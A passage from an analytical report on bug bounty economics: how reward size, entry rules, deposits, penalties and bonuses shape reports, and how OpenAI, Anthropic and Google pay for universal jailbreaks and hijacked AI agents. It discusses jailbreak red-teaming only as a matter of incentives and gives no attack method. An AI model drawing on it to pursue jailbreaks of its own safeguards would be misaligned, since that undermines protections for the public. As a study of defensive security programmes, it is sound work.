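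Wang and colleagues explain the results with two types of contributor. **Professional** contributors earn much of their income from security research and choose targets based on the reward. **Incidental** contributors come across flaws while using a product or searching as a hobby. They need enough money to make writing a report worthwhile, but a larger reward has little effect on how much they find. *Merchants of Vulnerabilities* (Gal-Or, Hydari and Telang, 2024) uses a similar distinction between experts and non-experts in its model. Wang and colleagues' explanation fits the records, but they couldn't test it directly because the Google data don't include contributors' occupations or hours.

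If the distinction is right, a flat reward works badly for a programme that wants both easy and difficult flaws. Suppose incidental contributors report 40 easy flaws a month for $500 each, and professionals will look for difficult ones only if success pays $20,000. A flat reward of $500 costs the company $20,000 a month and brings in no difficult flaws. Raising it to $20,000 attracts the professionals, but the same 40 easy flaws then cost $800,000 a month. With two tiers, the company pays $20,000 a month for the easy flaws and $20,000 for each difficult one.

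### Low elasticity across HackerOne

Sridhar and Ng (2021), in *Hacking for good*, found a weak response to pay across many companies. They had access to HackerOne's records of public and private programmes from August 2014 to January 2020, which included more than 50,000 valid reports. They estimated an elasticity of between 0.1 and 0.2 for a typical programme. In their main results, doubling the average bounty is associated with only about half an extra valid report a month, in a sample where the median programme received four a month.

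They concluded that money is not the main motive for most contributors, who may also want experience, a reputation or the satisfaction of helping. If so, small companies would benefit. A company's revenue and number of Twitter followers also made almost no difference to how many reports it received.

Sridhar and Ng thought their estimate was probably too low because they had no data on severity. Suppose contributors find two serious flaws in one month and ten minor ones in the next. The first month has a higher average bounty but fewer reports, so higher pay seems to have brought in less work. They corrected statistically for other sources of bias, such as companies tending to take longer over repairs when they receive many reports. They did not use a separate source of variation in the bounties, whereas Wang and colleagues could use the July 2024 change.

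Wang and colleagues estimate an elasticity of 0.21 for all flaws together at Google, almost the same as Sridhar and Ng's low estimate. Pay had a much larger effect on which flaws people looked for, but a count of valid reports doesn't measure that. If a veteran reports one very serious flaw a month instead of three minor ones, the count falls, even though the company may be much better off.

The rewards also differed in size. The median bounty in the HackerOne data was $367, and twice that would not pay for weeks of work on a difficult target. HackerOne's programme managers told Sridhar and Ng that inexperienced contributors care least about the amount, while the best ones have other offers and respond more to it. This agrees with Google's experience, but it is the managers' impression rather than a measured result.

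### Falling returns and new targets

Pay is only one reason people change targets. In the 35 public HackerOne programmes that Maillart and colleagues studied, most discoveries came within weeks of launch. The rate then fell roughly in proportion to 1/t^0.4, where t is the time since launch. At that pace, a programme receives about 40% as many valid reports in its tenth week as in its first, and about 21% as many after a year. Some programmes were exceptions, including Twitter's, where the rate hardly fell.

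The same researchers calculated a contributor's expected reward for continuing in one programme. They multiplied the chance of finding a kth flaw, which fell as 1/k^1.85, by the total reward for finding that many, which rose as k^1.40. The expected reward falls as 1/k^0.45, so it is about 35% as large for the tenth flaw as for the first. Across all programmes, it rises slightly, as k^0.19. A contributor therefore does better by moving between programmes than by staying in one, even before counting search time.

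The evidence is mixed on whether new programmes draw people away from older ones. In the simplest version of Maillart and colleagues' analysis, each new programme was associated with about 1.2 fewer reports that month in every existing one. Sridhar and Ng found no significant effect. They noted that companies may launch bounties when existing ones are doing well, which would distort the earlier estimate, and tried to correct for this by using news of data breaches, which may persuade companies to start a bounty. They also suggested that private programmes may lose fewer people to new launches because their contributors are a more stable group.

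Both studies found that older programmes receive fewer reports. Sridhar and Ng estimated that a programme at the 75th percentile of age received 2.6 fewer valid reports a month than one at the 25th percentile. A company that keeps its rewards constant should therefore expect findings to decline.

Maillart and colleagues advised companies to put more effort into recruiting new people than into keeping those who have done well, because each person brings a different mix of skills. Loyalty tiers favor keeping existing people instead. However, veterans at Google still found more valuable flaws when the reward for them increased. Loyalty bonuses may make more sense for people who can move to new kinds of target within a company than for those who keep searching the same one.

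### A larger crowd and more duplicates

In early 2020, many people lost their jobs or had to take leave because of the Covid-19 pandemic, and some turned to bug bounties. Many more people were then searching for bugs, without a matching increase in programmes. *The Simple Economics of an External Shock on a Crowdsourced Bug Bounty* (Zrahia, Gandal and colleagues, 2022) compares Bugcrowd's records for March to May in each year from 2017 to 2021.

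Between 2019 and 2020, the number of active contributors rose by 72%, and valid reports rose by 172%, from 9,525 to 25,864. But the share of valid reports that earned money fell from 36% to 16%, mainly because so many were duplicates. These percentages imply that paid reports rose only from about 3,400 to 4,100, or roughly one additional paid report for every twenty additional valid reports.

Companies opened more private programmes in 2020, but most newcomers could enter only public ones. Only 7% of valid reports to public programmes earned money that year, compared with 20–22% in 2019 and 2021. In private programmes, the share fell from 57% to 37%.

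Across the platform, the average payment for a valid report, counting duplicates, fell by 66% to $122. The *Crowdsearch* model predicts this kind of fall when more people compete for the same rewards. People who joined during the 2020 period made 89% fewer submissions in the same months of 2021, while submissions from earlier groups fell by 43% to 62% in their second year. Low earnings may have discouraged the 2020 group, and many had probably gone back to other work.

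A higher reward could cause the same problem if it attracts more people to the same flaws. The Google study can't show whether it did, because Wang and colleagues merged duplicates before counting. Contributors may have done a lot of extra unpaid work that doesn't appear in the results. Such work hurts contributors first, but the company also has to check the duplicates and may lose people who are tired of finding flaws too late.

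### How unevenly people contribute

A small fraction of contributors produce much of the output. Sridhar and Ng cite a figure that 7% of HackerOne's contributors submitted nearly 40% of the valid reports, which is about nine times as many per person as everyone else. Maillart and colleagues found a similar pattern within individual programmes. Among the more productive contributors, those who found ten times as many flaws were about 43 times as rare.

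On Bugcrowd, the 100 highest earners received 43% of all rewards in 2017 but only 23% in 2020. The platform grew quickly, so 100 people were a smaller share of its contributors in 2020, and the drop doesn't necessarily mean that ability became more evenly spread.

Success also depends on more than skill. Productive contributors may work longer hours, and a good record brings invitations to private programmes, where there is less competition. Zrahia and colleagues found that people who stayed on Bugcrowd were paid for a larger share of their valid reports each year. They may have learned from experience, or less successful contributors may have left. Between 71% and 76% of newcomers were gone by their second year.

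The less productive 93% of contributors on HackerOne made about 60% of the valid reports. A company that dealt only with the top 7% would have lost most of the valid reports, unless the top contributors had later found the same flaws. The figures don't show how many of the missed flaws were important, because they count reports regardless of harm.

### From software flaws to AI models

Wang and colleagues ended their main analysis in December 2024, before AI tools for finding bugs became widespread. Their less complete data for 2025 suggest that the number of newcomers to Google's main programme, which had been steady, began to grow, as did the number who found a bug. This could be a delayed effect of the higher rewards, or AI tools may have made it easier to start. AI-generated reports also placed a heavy load on reviewers in 2025. A large reward that attracted a few skilled newcomers in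 2024 might now attract many more people.

When a search tool costs a few cents to run, even a small reward is worth pursuing. If many people run similar tools on the same system, they will probably find the same easy flaws, and duplicates could rise as they did on Bugcrowd in 2020. Skilled people may also use the tools to find flaws that nobody would have found by hand, and then a steep schedule could work even better than it did at Google. We can't tell from the 2024 records which effect is larger.

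Contributors respond to differences in rewards when they know in advance which targets pay more, which is probably the most useful lesson for AI developers. A developer could apply it by publishing separate reward amounts for each system and each kind of harm. A general promise to pay more for severe jailbreaks would probably get a weaker response.

The decline in findings over time may not apply as closely to AI systems. Software flaws become scarcer as companies repair them, but a jailbreak technique may keep producing variations after the developer blocks the first version. New models also give contributors new systems to test. In 2025, Google added AI products to its abuse programme, and most of the additional high-merit findings concerned those products. Maillart and colleagues suggested temporarily raising rewards after a major software update, and an AI developer could do the same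 when it releases a model.

The elasticities are a poor guide to the price of a universal jailbreak, because Google could be almost certain that its most important products contained more flaws, and contributors had already found a few. New safeguards may have no universal jailbreak, in which case contributors won't find one however large the reward is.

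## Keeping out low-quality reports without losing skilled contributors

An AI tool can write a convincing report of a nonexistent flaw in seconds, but a reviewer may need hours to find out that it is wrong. Poor reports were common before these tools. The security company Sophos has paid for only 19% of reports (1,343 of 7,091) since it opened its public bounty in December 2017, according to its *Bug bounties in the Mythos era*. But people used to need some knowledge of the software to write a plausible report, which limited how many each person could send.

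### From invented flaws to too many real ones

The best-documented case is curl, a free program for transferring data over the internet, which started a bounty with HackerOne in 2019. By July 2025 it had paid more than $90,000 for 81 genuine flaws, as its lead developer, Daniel Stenberg, wrote in *Death by a thousand slops* (2025). Only about 5% of the reports received so far that year had been genuine, and about 20% were "AI slop", plausible but worthless text from an AI model. Three or four people reviewed each report, each spending between half an hour and three hours on it. At a 5% success rate, that is 30 to 240 hours of work for every genuine flaw, and some reviewers had only about three hours a week for curl.

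curl ended its bug bounty on 31 January 2026. In a notice quoted in TechRadar's *Curl will stop bug bounties program due to avalanche of AI slop*, the project said the money encouraged people to make up problems. Reports fell sharply in February, but curl had also moved reporting from HackerOne to GitHub. In *curl security moves again* (2026), Stenberg thought people might not have found the new address yet.

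When curl returned to HackerOne in March, still without rewards, reports rose to about double the 2025 rate. According to *High-Quality Chaos* (Stenberg, 2026), the share that curl confirmed as vulnerabilities recovered to 15–16%, and slop stopped being a problem. By late May, curl was receiving more than one report a day (Stenberg, quoted in Willison, 2026, *26th May 2026*).

Ending the bounty probably doesn't explain the improvement. People from 27 other open-source projects told Stenberg in an informal poll they saw the same trend, and those projects are unlikely to have all changed their rewards at once. Better AI tools are a more likely cause. The curl case shows that a project can receive a flood of reports without paying for any of them.

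By mid-November, curl had confirmed 81 vulnerabilities in 2026, according to the blog that carries Stenberg's *curl on OSS-Scanner* (2026). Its bounty had taken six years to reach the same number. Genuine flaws also take time to assess and fix, so the maintainers were more overloaded than before. They accepted no reports in July. From 26 October, they asked people to report low- and medium-severity flaws in public so that others could help with the work, as Stenberg explains in *Scrutinize our assessments*. More than 90% of submissions in recent years had been below high severity. Public reporting gives attackers a little longer to use these flaws before users install a fix.

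Commercial platforms had the same problem. Bugcrowd reported in March 2026 that its queue had grown by more than 334% during a three-week spike. Some of the reports came from novices who had not checked their AI tools' output, and some came from automated systems that sent reports in bulk.

Other reports appeared to come from security firms that were training AI systems. The firms sent thin reports from many accounts and used Bugcrowd's decisions as feedback on which findings were valid. They would get this feedback even if they never earned a reward, so lowering rewards would do little to deter them.

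### What entry rules reveal about skill

Bounty platforms and companies have responded with rules about who may submit reports and how. *Bug Bounty Programs in the AI Era* (Oyama, Kamba and Ota, 2026) collects many of these rules. The rules differ in how much they reveal about a contributor's ability and in which skilled people they keep out.

Requiring a **proof of concept**, a working demonstration of the flaw, comes closest to testing the skill a company wants. GitHub's *Raising the bar* asks newcomers to prepare one before submitting anything. But some people find flaws they can't lawfully demonstrate. GitGuardian, a security company, reported leaked private keys and received no reward because reviewers wanted proof that the keys could be exploited, which would have meant carrying out an attack.

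A working demonstration also doesn't prove that a flaw matters. In November 2026, an Anthropic scanning service sent the curl project 45 claimed vulnerabilities with steps to reproduce them. The maintainers still had to judge each one, and they confirmed five as vulnerabilities and classed 36 as ordinary bugs.

Cantina, a platform for testing blockchain software, requires a **deposit** with each bounty submission. It keeps the money if the report is spam or low-effort AI output and refunds it for an honest mistake. Suppose a valid report earns R, an invalid one loses the deposit D, and writing either costs almost nothing. Sending a report is worthwhile only if its chance of being valid is above

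D / (R + D)

With a $1,000 reward and a $50 deposit, submitting a report is worthwhile only if it has at least a 4.8% chance of earning the reward. The deposit therefore discourages people from submitting reports they doubt, regardless of skill. With a $20,000 reward, the same deposit stops only reports with less than a 0.25% chance. Restoring the 4.8% threshold would take a $1,000 deposit, which many able people couldn't afford to risk. Neither deposit would stop a novice who believes everything an AI tool produces, at least until they had lost a few. Stenberg considered a refundable fee for curl but thought it hostile for an open-source project, and curl had no system for collecting one.

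**Limits on newcomers** force them to choose which report to send first, though they don't measure skill directly. Immunefi, another blockchain platform, allows a new contributor one report every 24 hours until one earns a reward. A skilled newcomer who finds five flaws in a day could lose some of the rewards to rivals who report the same flaws first.

People can evade such limits by opening more accounts, so in May 2026 Bugcrowd began requiring identity checks for the bounties it manages. It also limits how many reports a poorly performing account can have under review at once. Identity checks prevent people from escaping a bad record, but they exclude those who need to stay anonymous and, as Oyama and colleagues note, everyone in some countries. Bugcrowd still lets unverified people report flaws through its disclosure programmes.

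**Track-record thresholds** use past results as evidence of skill. Code4rena bases submission limits on a score from earlier reports, and Sherlock withholds payment until a contributor has submitted enough valid reports. The Node.js project blocks newcomers who have no score. These rules work only if people have a record to judge, and Stenberg says that most reports to projects like curl come from people who have never sent them one.

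The length of record a platform needs depends on what it wants to detect. Under Bugcrowd's March rules, ten consecutive invalid reports lead to a review and possibly a 30-day suspension. Someone whose reports are valid 5% of the time has a 60% chance of starting with ten invalid ones. At 20% validity the chance is 11%, and at 50% it is 0.1%. Ten invalid reports in a row are therefore good evidence of a very weak contributor. A total of ten invalid reports, the threshold for an identity check under the same rules, is poor evidence, because even someone who is right half the time will reach it after about 20 reports.

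Bugcrowd permanently **bans** people who send low-effort reports in bulk. This targets conduct more than ability, and anyone wrongly banned can appeal. **Invitation-only** programmes give the company the most control over who takes part, and they get fewer duplicate reports. But the company has to recognise skilled people in advance, and Google couldn't have picked the most productive newcomers of late 2024 from the records of its other programmes. AI bounties that vet applicants face the same problem.

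### Experts, non-experts and attackers in one race

Keeping out a skilled contributor harms a company more if an attacker then finds a flaw the contributor would have reported. *Merchants of Vulnerabilities* (Gal-Or, Hydari and Telang) models this as a race between contributors and attackers. Oyama and colleagues restate the model and build on it.

The company first chooses when to release its software and how much to pay for severe and non-severe flaws. Three groups then decide how hard to search. Non-experts look only for non-severe flaws, because severe ones would take them too much effort. Attackers look only for severe flaws, because non-severe ones are worth almost nothing to them. Experts can look for both, but Oyama and colleagues use a version of the model in which experts concentrate on severe flaws.

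If an expert finds a severe flaw first, the company pays a bounty. If an attacker finds it first, the company suffers a breach and then repairs the flaw. With n experts who each make effort α and m attackers who each make effort μ, the chance that a particular expert wins the race is

(s − 1)α / (s × [(n − 1)α + mμ]), where s = n + m

This is roughly the expert's own effort divided by everyone else's. Effort α has a cost of ½cα², where c measures how difficult the search is, so each additional unit of effort is harder than the last. Experts weigh this cost against the bounty and the reputation they would gain from a valid report.

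In a model by Gal-Or and colleagues, a higher bounty for severe flaws makes experts search harder, so attackers win less often. A company with well-chosen bounties also earns more than one with no programme. But the model assumes a fixed number of experts and that companies can process reports for free.

Oyama and colleagues relaxed both assumptions. They added a cost of taking part, such as the time needed to prepare a proof of concept or the risk of losing a deposit. Experts join until the next one would expect to earn no more than this cost. Attackers don't bear it because they never use the platform. The company also pays a triage cost of β × nα, which is proportional to the experts' total effort. The parameter β combines the cost of handling a report with the number of reports that a unit of effort produces.

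### When an entry cost helps the company

The main example has ten attackers, a 50% chance that a severe flaw is present at release, and a breach cost of 30 units. The company keeps the bounty fixed at 20.46. When the platform raises the cost of taking part from 0.1285 to 0.175, the number of experts falls from 25.8 to 8.8. So many leave because each departure only slightly improves the odds for those who remain.

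The remaining experts each work 17% harder, but total effort falls by 60%, from 9.25 to 3.68. Attackers therefore win 41% more often. The published figures imply that expected breach damage rises from about 8.6 to 12.2, while bounty spending falls from about 4.5 to 2.1. The company is worse off by 1.18 before counting triage.

Despite this loss, the company saves β × (9.25 − 3.68), or 5.57β, on triage. It breaks even when 5.57β = 1.18, or β ≈ 0.211.

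| Triage burden (β) | Company's cost before | Company's cost after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 13.10 | 14.28 | +1.18 |
| 0.2 | 14.95 | 15.01 | +0.06 |
| 0.4 | 16.80 | 15.75 | −1.05 |
| 0.8 | 20.50 | 17.22 | −3.28 |

The entry cost benefits the company when triage costs more than a certain threshold and hurts it when triage costs less. The threshold isn't in dollars per report, and Oyama and colleagues chose the example's values to allow comparison with the earlier model rather than estimating them from data. They found a positive threshold in all 14 sets of values they tried.

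The threshold rises from 0.118 when a breach causes 10 units of damage to 0.849 when it causes 100. In the latter case, the higher entry cost drives every expert away. So a company with more to lose from an attack should be more reluctant to make entry harder. The platform may not notice the harm, because each remaining expert's chance of winning rises from 1.7% to 2.3%, which looks like an improvement in the platform's statistics.

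In this example, a company that keeps adjusting its bounty never gains from the higher entry cost. If it wants fewer experts, it can lower the bounty and save money on every payment. The entry cost also drives experts away, but the company gets nothing from the time and effort they spend meeting it, and must offer a larger bounty to attract any given number of experts. At β = 0.2, the higher entry cost raises the company's best bounty from 17.3 to 19.7, but the number of experts falls from 15.0 to 6.3 and the company's total cost rises from 14.56 to 14.99. The loss shrinks as triage becomes more expensive and disappears at β ≈ 0.30, but by then the best bounty is so low that nobody takes part.

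A company can't observe how many attackers it has or how hard they search, so Oyama and colleagues suggest a test that doesn't require this information. The test multiplies the drop in valid severe reports by the cost of one breach. If an entry rule saves more than that on triage and bounties, it has helped. Suppose a rule saves $300,000, a breach costs $50,000, and the company receives five fewer valid severe reports. Even if attackers exploited all five unreported flaws, the damage would be $250,000, so the rule was worthwhile. With ten fewer reports, the damage could reach $500,000, but the test would be inconclusive because attackers might find only a few of the flaws.

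### Adding the junk reports

The model's weakest assumption is that the number of reports follows the experts' effort. Entry rules exist to block low-quality reports from novices and automated systems, but Oyama and colleagues acknowledge that their model contains no such reports, so their calculation omits the benefit of blocking them.

Counting junk reports could easily reverse the result. Suppose each unit of expert effort in the example produces one valid report, and any report costs 0.05 to triage, which is far below the threshold. The entry cost then leaves the company worse off by 0.90. But if only 5% of all reports are valid, as at curl in mid-2025, about 176 junk reports arrive alongside the experts' 9.25. Blocking 18 of them, about a tenth, would save enough to cover the loss. If the people who send junk can avoid the rule by opening new accounts, the company gets no such saving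 and still loses experts.

The flood also weakens the argument that a company can adjust its bounty instead of setting entry rules. Oyama and colleagues found an exception to that result when taking part is so easy that experts would do it for free. The company then can't reduce their number by paying less, and making it harder to take part can help. Curl was in a similar position after January 2026. It had cut its reward to zero and still received more reports than it could handle, so it had to use other limits, including a month in which it accepted no reports.

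Entry rules may even make participation easier for skilled people, which the model doesn't allow. A rule that removes enough junk reports could save experts more waiting time than it adds in preparation. Bugcrowd quotes a contributor with almost ten years' experience who complained that reports like theirs were buried among AI slop, and it now lets people with good records skip ahead in the triage queue.

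The race with attackers may also matter less than the example suggests. Oyama and colleagues cite RAND Corporation research in which a second party found fewer than 1% of flaws within 90 days, but about 40% over 14 years. If attackers seldom look for the same flaws as contributors, losing some experts does less damage. When Oyama and colleagues gave attackers a more realistic success rate by reducing their gains, the threshold fell to between 0.03 and 0.20.

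### Why reviewers reject reports

Different rules screen out different kinds of bad reports. *From Reviewers' Lens* (Zheng, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) examined 9,942 public HackerOne reports, including 1,400 that reviewers had rejected. It sorted the reasons for rejection in the largest category, flaws that expose information. Some rejected reports described problems that reviewers couldn't reproduce or that lay outside the programme's scope. Others correctly described something harmless, such as a public version number, a test password or a feature that the company had designed that way. Requiring a proof of concept would stop many of the unreproducible reports but few of those about harmless behaviour. To avoid submitting the latter, a contributor has to understand what the company considers a risk.

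Automatic filters have similar trouble. When Zheng and colleagues asked GPT-5 to judge reports, it accepted 91% of the valid ones but rejected only 28% of the invalid ones. It did much better on information-exposure reports when they also showed it similar past reports, with the reasons for any rejections.

Suppose a company uses these filters on 1,000 reports, of which 150 are valid. The table uses the rates that Zheng and colleagues measured on information-exposure reports.

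| Filter | Reports left to review | Share of them valid | Valid reports lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1,000 | 15% | 0 |
| GPT-5 alone | 732 | 18% | 19 |
| GPT-5 with similar past reports | 256 | 52% | 16 |

The better filter removes about three-quarters of the triage work. Oyama and colleagues argue that a filter beats a general entry cost if it rejects few genuine reports, because it saves triage time without driving experts away. But this filter rejects 11% of valid reports, which reduces a skilled contributor's expected earnings by about the same proportion. Human checks on a sample of the rejected reports would reduce this loss. The filter may also do worse on new kinds of jailbreak, because there are few past reports to compare them with.

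Zheng and colleagues also found signs that a good reputation helps a contributor in borderline cases. They compared 259 pairs of very similar reports with different outcomes. The contributor with the higher reputation had the better outcome in 155 pairs, and the one with the lower reputation did in 66. If this reflects favouritism, a track-record threshold makes it worse, because a lenient decision would also help the same person meet the threshold later.

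But the evidence for favouritism is weak. The reputation scores came from contributors' public profiles, so they may include points earned after the reports in question. Many pairs may also involve different companies with good reasons to disagree. In one pair, two people reported that an attacker could trick users into clicking hidden buttons. One company fixed the problem, while the other said no sensitive action was possible on the affected page.

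### Penalising bad reports or paying more for good ones

A company can reduce triage work by receiving fewer bad reports or by making each report quicker to check. *Demystifying the Mythos or Disrupting Bugonomics?* (Pesoli, Errico and Cavallaro, 2026) separates the cost of producing a possible finding from the cost of validating it. In its model, validation costs hw/π per genuine flaw, where h is the hours spent on each report, w is the checker's hourly cost, and π is the share of reports that are genuine. If each report takes two hours to check and 5% are genuine, each genuine flaw takes 40 hours of checking. An entry rule that doubled the share of genuine reports would cut this to 20 hours, as would clear instructions that halved the checking time per report.

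Stenberg asks contributors for a short introduction in their own words, a script that reproduces the flaw, and if possible a proposed fix. These can save the maintainers time. Without the script, for example, they have to write one themselves.

Contributors validate their reports, but the company gets most of the benefit. Laszka, Zhao and Grossklags addressed this mismatch in *Banishing Misaligned Incentives for Validating Reports in Bug-Bounty Platforms* (2016). Their model includes the cost of processing invalid reports, as Oyama and colleagues note, but not the race with attackers.

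Suppose an AI tool gives a contributor a possible flaw with a 15% chance of being real. A valid report earns $1,000, and checking the flaw properly takes $100 worth of time. On average, the contributor makes $150 by reporting the flaw unchecked, but only $50 by checking it first and reporting it only if it is real. The contributor therefore reports it unchecked, and the company has to check it instead.

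A penalty for invalid reports would change this decision if it exceeded $118 (100/0.85). A bonus for complete, checked reports would have to exceed $667 (100/0.15), because the contributor collects it only if the flaw is real. If the flaw had a 60% chance of being real, the penalty would have to exceed $250 and the bonus $167. In general, if checking costs k and the flaw has a probability p of being real, the penalty must exceed k/(1 − p) and the bonus k/p.

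Programs can therefore cheaply deter people with weak leads by using penalties, and get better reports from people with strong leads by using bonuses. A 15% quality bonus, like the one OpenAI offers, would add $150 to the $1,000 reward, which makes checking worthwhile only for someone already at least two-thirds sure of their lead.

Penalties also fall on skilled people when reviewers make mistakes or disagree about severity. Of the 45 findings from Anthropic's scanner, 41 identified real problems, but a strict penalty would have applied to the 36 that curl classed as ordinary bugs. With a bonus, a contributor who loses a dispute only misses the extra money. Because severity is especially hard to judge for jailbreaks, it would be safer to limit penalties there to clearly fabricated reports.

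A third approach is to pay only for reports with a working demonstration. In the example, an unchecked report would then earn nothing, so the contributor would check any lead with more than a 10% chance of being real. This costs the company no extra money, but the company would miss flaws that people notice and can't demonstrate. It could instead pay $300 for a valid but incomplete report and the full $1,000 for a complete one. The $700 difference is enough to make the contributor check the flaw. People with very weak leads would still have a reason to send them for the chance of $300, so the company would also need to limit how many incomplete reports each person can have under review.

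These schemes all become cheaper as AI tools get better at checking their own findings. If checking costs $10 instead of $100, a bonus of $67 or a penalty of $12 is enough. This may partly explain why curl's reports improved in 2026 even though it offered neither a bonus nor a penalty. An AI developer may have a further advantage with jailbreaks, because it can automatically run a submitted prompt many times and measure how often it works before a person reads the report. People would then need to review only the attacks that work, mainly to decide how much harm the answers could do.

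## What AI developers pay for and what their programmes have found

Anyone can earn money from OpenAI by reporting a software flaw or a way to hijack an AI agent, but the company pays for jailbreaks mainly through private programmes whose members it selects. Anthropic also vets people before they can join its main jailbreak bounty. Both companies have raised their top rewards since 2024, but contributors still can't tell in advance what most findings would earn.

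The table compares four programmes. The terms of the two jailbreak bounties come from OpenAI and from Anthropic's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* (2026). SecurityWeek gives the maximum reward for OpenAI's Safety Bug Bounty, and Help Net Security describes the security rewards that OpenAI introduced in November 2026.

| Programme | What it covers | Who may enter | Reward | Partial success | Confidentiality |
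|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Bio Bounty (July 2026) | Universal jailbreaks for a fixed biosafety challenge | Applicants whom OpenAI selects | $50,000 | Smaller awards at OpenAI's discretion | Non-disclosure agreement |
| Anthropic Model Safety Bug Bounty (March 2026) | Universal jailbreaks for a fixed set of harmful biological questions | Applicants whom Anthropic accepts | Up to $35,000 for each novel one | Pay depends on how detailed and accurate the answers are | Non-disclosure agreement, even for jailbreaks that no longer work |
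| OpenAI Safety Bug Bounty (March 2026) | Hijacked agents, leaks of OpenAI's proprietary information, evasion of account controls | The public | Up to $7,500 | No set awards | No non-disclosure agreement in the launch announcement |
| OpenAI Security Bug Bounty (November 2026) | Software vulnerabilities in ChatGPT, Codex and other products | The public | Up to $30,000 for a critical flaw or $100,000 for an exceptional one, before bonuses | Less severe flaws earn less | Responsible disclosure |

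Anthropic gives accepted participants the list of questions and free use of a model with the same safeguards as its latest public one. Free access lowers the cost of searching, and in the *Crowdsearch* model, halving that cost attracts as many people from a large crowd as doubling the prize does. OpenAI asks applicants for their name, affiliation and experience, so a skilled amateur with no employer in the field may have little to list.

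Google's AI bounty is closer to OpenAI's two public programmes. It pays for ways to make an AI product act against its user, for example by stealing private data, and excludes jailbreaks. Google gave AI products their own programme in October 2025, offering up to $20,000 for the worst flaws in its main products, or up to $30,000 with bonuses for good reports and new kinds of flaw. It said contributors had earned more than $430,000 for AI flaws over the previous two years.

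### How OpenAI's bonuses stack up

OpenAI's November 2026 security schedule sets a base award by severity and multiplies it by bonuses for report quality, loyalty and, during short campaigns, work on newly launched features. The base awards also rose, with the midpoints of the ranges for medium, high and critical flaws more than quadrupling on average.

According to Clubic's *Jusqu'à 172 000 dollars pour découvrir une faille dans ChatGPT*, one of OpenAI's examples raises the reward for a flaw that lets an attacker take over a ChatGPT account with a single click from $6,500 to $51,577, although the figures are illustrative and OpenAI hasn't paid this sum to anyone. The new total matches the $30,000 maximum for a critical flaw multiplied by the bonuses from OpenAI's $171,925 example.

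| Part of the reward | Multiplier | Amount added | Running total | What it depends on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base award | | $30,000 | $30,000 | How severe the flaw is |
| Campaign bonus | 1.30 | $9,000 | $39,000 | Whether the feature is new |
| Report quality | 1.15 | $5,850 | $44,850 | How well the contributor demonstrates the flaw |
| Top loyalty tier | 1.15 | $6,727 | $51,577 | The contributor's past record |

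The first $39,000 depends on the flaw and where it is, and the next $5,850 depends on the report. Only the last $6,727, about 13% of the total, depends on who sends it. A newcomer who sent an identical report would receive $44,850.

Because the loyalty bonus is a percentage, it is worth most to people who find the worst flaws. The top tier adds $22,425 to a base award of $100,000 for an exceptional flaw. This gives a proven expert a strong reason to keep working on OpenAI's products instead of a competitor's. But some of the money probably goes to people who would have stayed anyway. At Google, veterans found more of the most valuable flaws after the rewards for those flaws rose.

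The campaign bonus is better suited than the loyalty tiers to directing people's work. Contributors know which features are new before they start, so they can choose to test them, just as Google's contributors could choose to test its most important products. They can't raise their loyalty tier in time to earn more for the flaw they are about to report.

The quality bonus also has a much larger effect on severe flaws, adding $4,500 to a base award of $30,000 but $150 to an award of $1,000. For the larger award, spending $1,000 worth of time on a demonstration therefore pays off if the contributor is at least 22% sure the flaw is real.

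The severity rating affects the payment more than all three bonuses combined. A contributor with every bonus could receive $171,925 if OpenAI rates a flaw as exceptional, but $51,577 if it rates the flaw as critical, a difference of about $120,000. The bonuses on the critical flaw total less than $22,000. The published amounts are maximums, so reviewers decide both which level applies and how much to pay within it.

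OpenAI applied the new ranges to reports still waiting for an award. It also promised to pay the difference to people whose awards in the previous 30 days would have been higher under the new rules. Without these measures, somebody who expects a $6,500 reward to rise to $30,000 next month would gain by waiting, and the flaw would stay open in the meantime. If contributors expect OpenAI to do the same at the next increase, they have less reason to delay reporting.

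### One prize for a universal jailbreak

OpenAI's first bounties for biological risks, in 2025, offered winner-takes-all prizes of $25,000 for a single prompt that worked on all ten questions and $10,000 for a set of prompts. OpenAI's *GPT-5 Bio Bug Bounty Program* (2025) required the single prompt to get each answer in a new chat without triggering moderation.

In April 2026, OpenAI reduced the number of questions to five for its GPT-5.5 round. It kept the $25,000 prize but no longer listed the $10,000 one. If a prompt has a 90% chance of working on each question, independently of the others, it has a 59% chance of passing a five-question test in one attempt, compared with 35% for a ten-question test. The shorter test is therefore easier to pass unless its questions are harder.

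Three months later, OpenAI doubled the prize to $50,000 and made the programme permanent. In its announcement, OpenAI offers the money for "a universal jailbreak" and does not state that only the first one counts. If OpenAI has dropped that condition, people who find different universal jailbreaks no longer compete for the same money.

The prize rewards a technique that works on every question. Such a technique is more dangerous than one that works on a single question, because someone trying to make a biological weapon would need help with many steps. OpenAI can also define success before anybody starts, which avoids much of the argument about severity. The prize selects for people who think they can find a general and reliable technique and can afford to spend weeks on it without pay.

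But OpenAI doesn't guarantee payment for useful partial results. A technique that gets the model to answer four of the five questions may exploit the same weakness as one that gets it to answer all five, and blocking it early might prevent the complete version. Someone who finds the partial technique has good reason to keep quiet and continue working, and may never report it if they give up.

Suppose someone has found four answers, and another week of work would cost them $4,000 in time. If the only reward is a $50,000 prize for finding them all, they should continue if they have more than an 8% chance of getting the last answer. Otherwise they should stop, and they gain nothing by writing up the four they have.

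Now suppose the company guarantees $10,000 for four answers. A fifth answer then adds only $40,000, so the person needs at least a 10% chance of finding it to make the extra week worthwhile. A few people will stop sooner, but everyone with four answers now has a reason to report their partial technique.

A guaranteed partial award could become expensive. If ten people reach four answers with the same trick, the company owes $100,000 for one partial discovery. It could pay only the first person to report the trick, but that would bring back the race to report first and the problem of deciding whether two jailbreaks are the same.

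OpenAI avoids this commitment by saying that it may make smaller awards for partial success. It can look at a technique first and pay only if it learns something, but contributors can't count on the money. To someone who thinks there is a 20% chance of receiving $10,000, the award is worth $2,000. That is enough to justify a day writing up a technique they already have, but not several weeks searching for one. Discretionary awards are therefore more likely to bring in partial findings that people already have than to attract people who doubt they can win the main prize.

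Anthropic pays for each novel universal jailbreak, so a second person can still earn a reward with a different technique. The amount depends on how detailed and accurate the model's answers are, so a jailbreak that produces vague answers to every question earns less than one that produces precise answers. The terms don't specify what a contributor would earn for precise answers to most, but not all, of the questions.

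In the earlier example of a hard-to-find universal jailbreak, nobody would search for less than $40,000. OpenAI's old prize and Anthropic's current maximum are both lower. Yet Anthropic attracted hundreds of people to its tests with smaller rewards. They may have expected better odds or a partial award, or cared about more than the money.

### What the programmes have found

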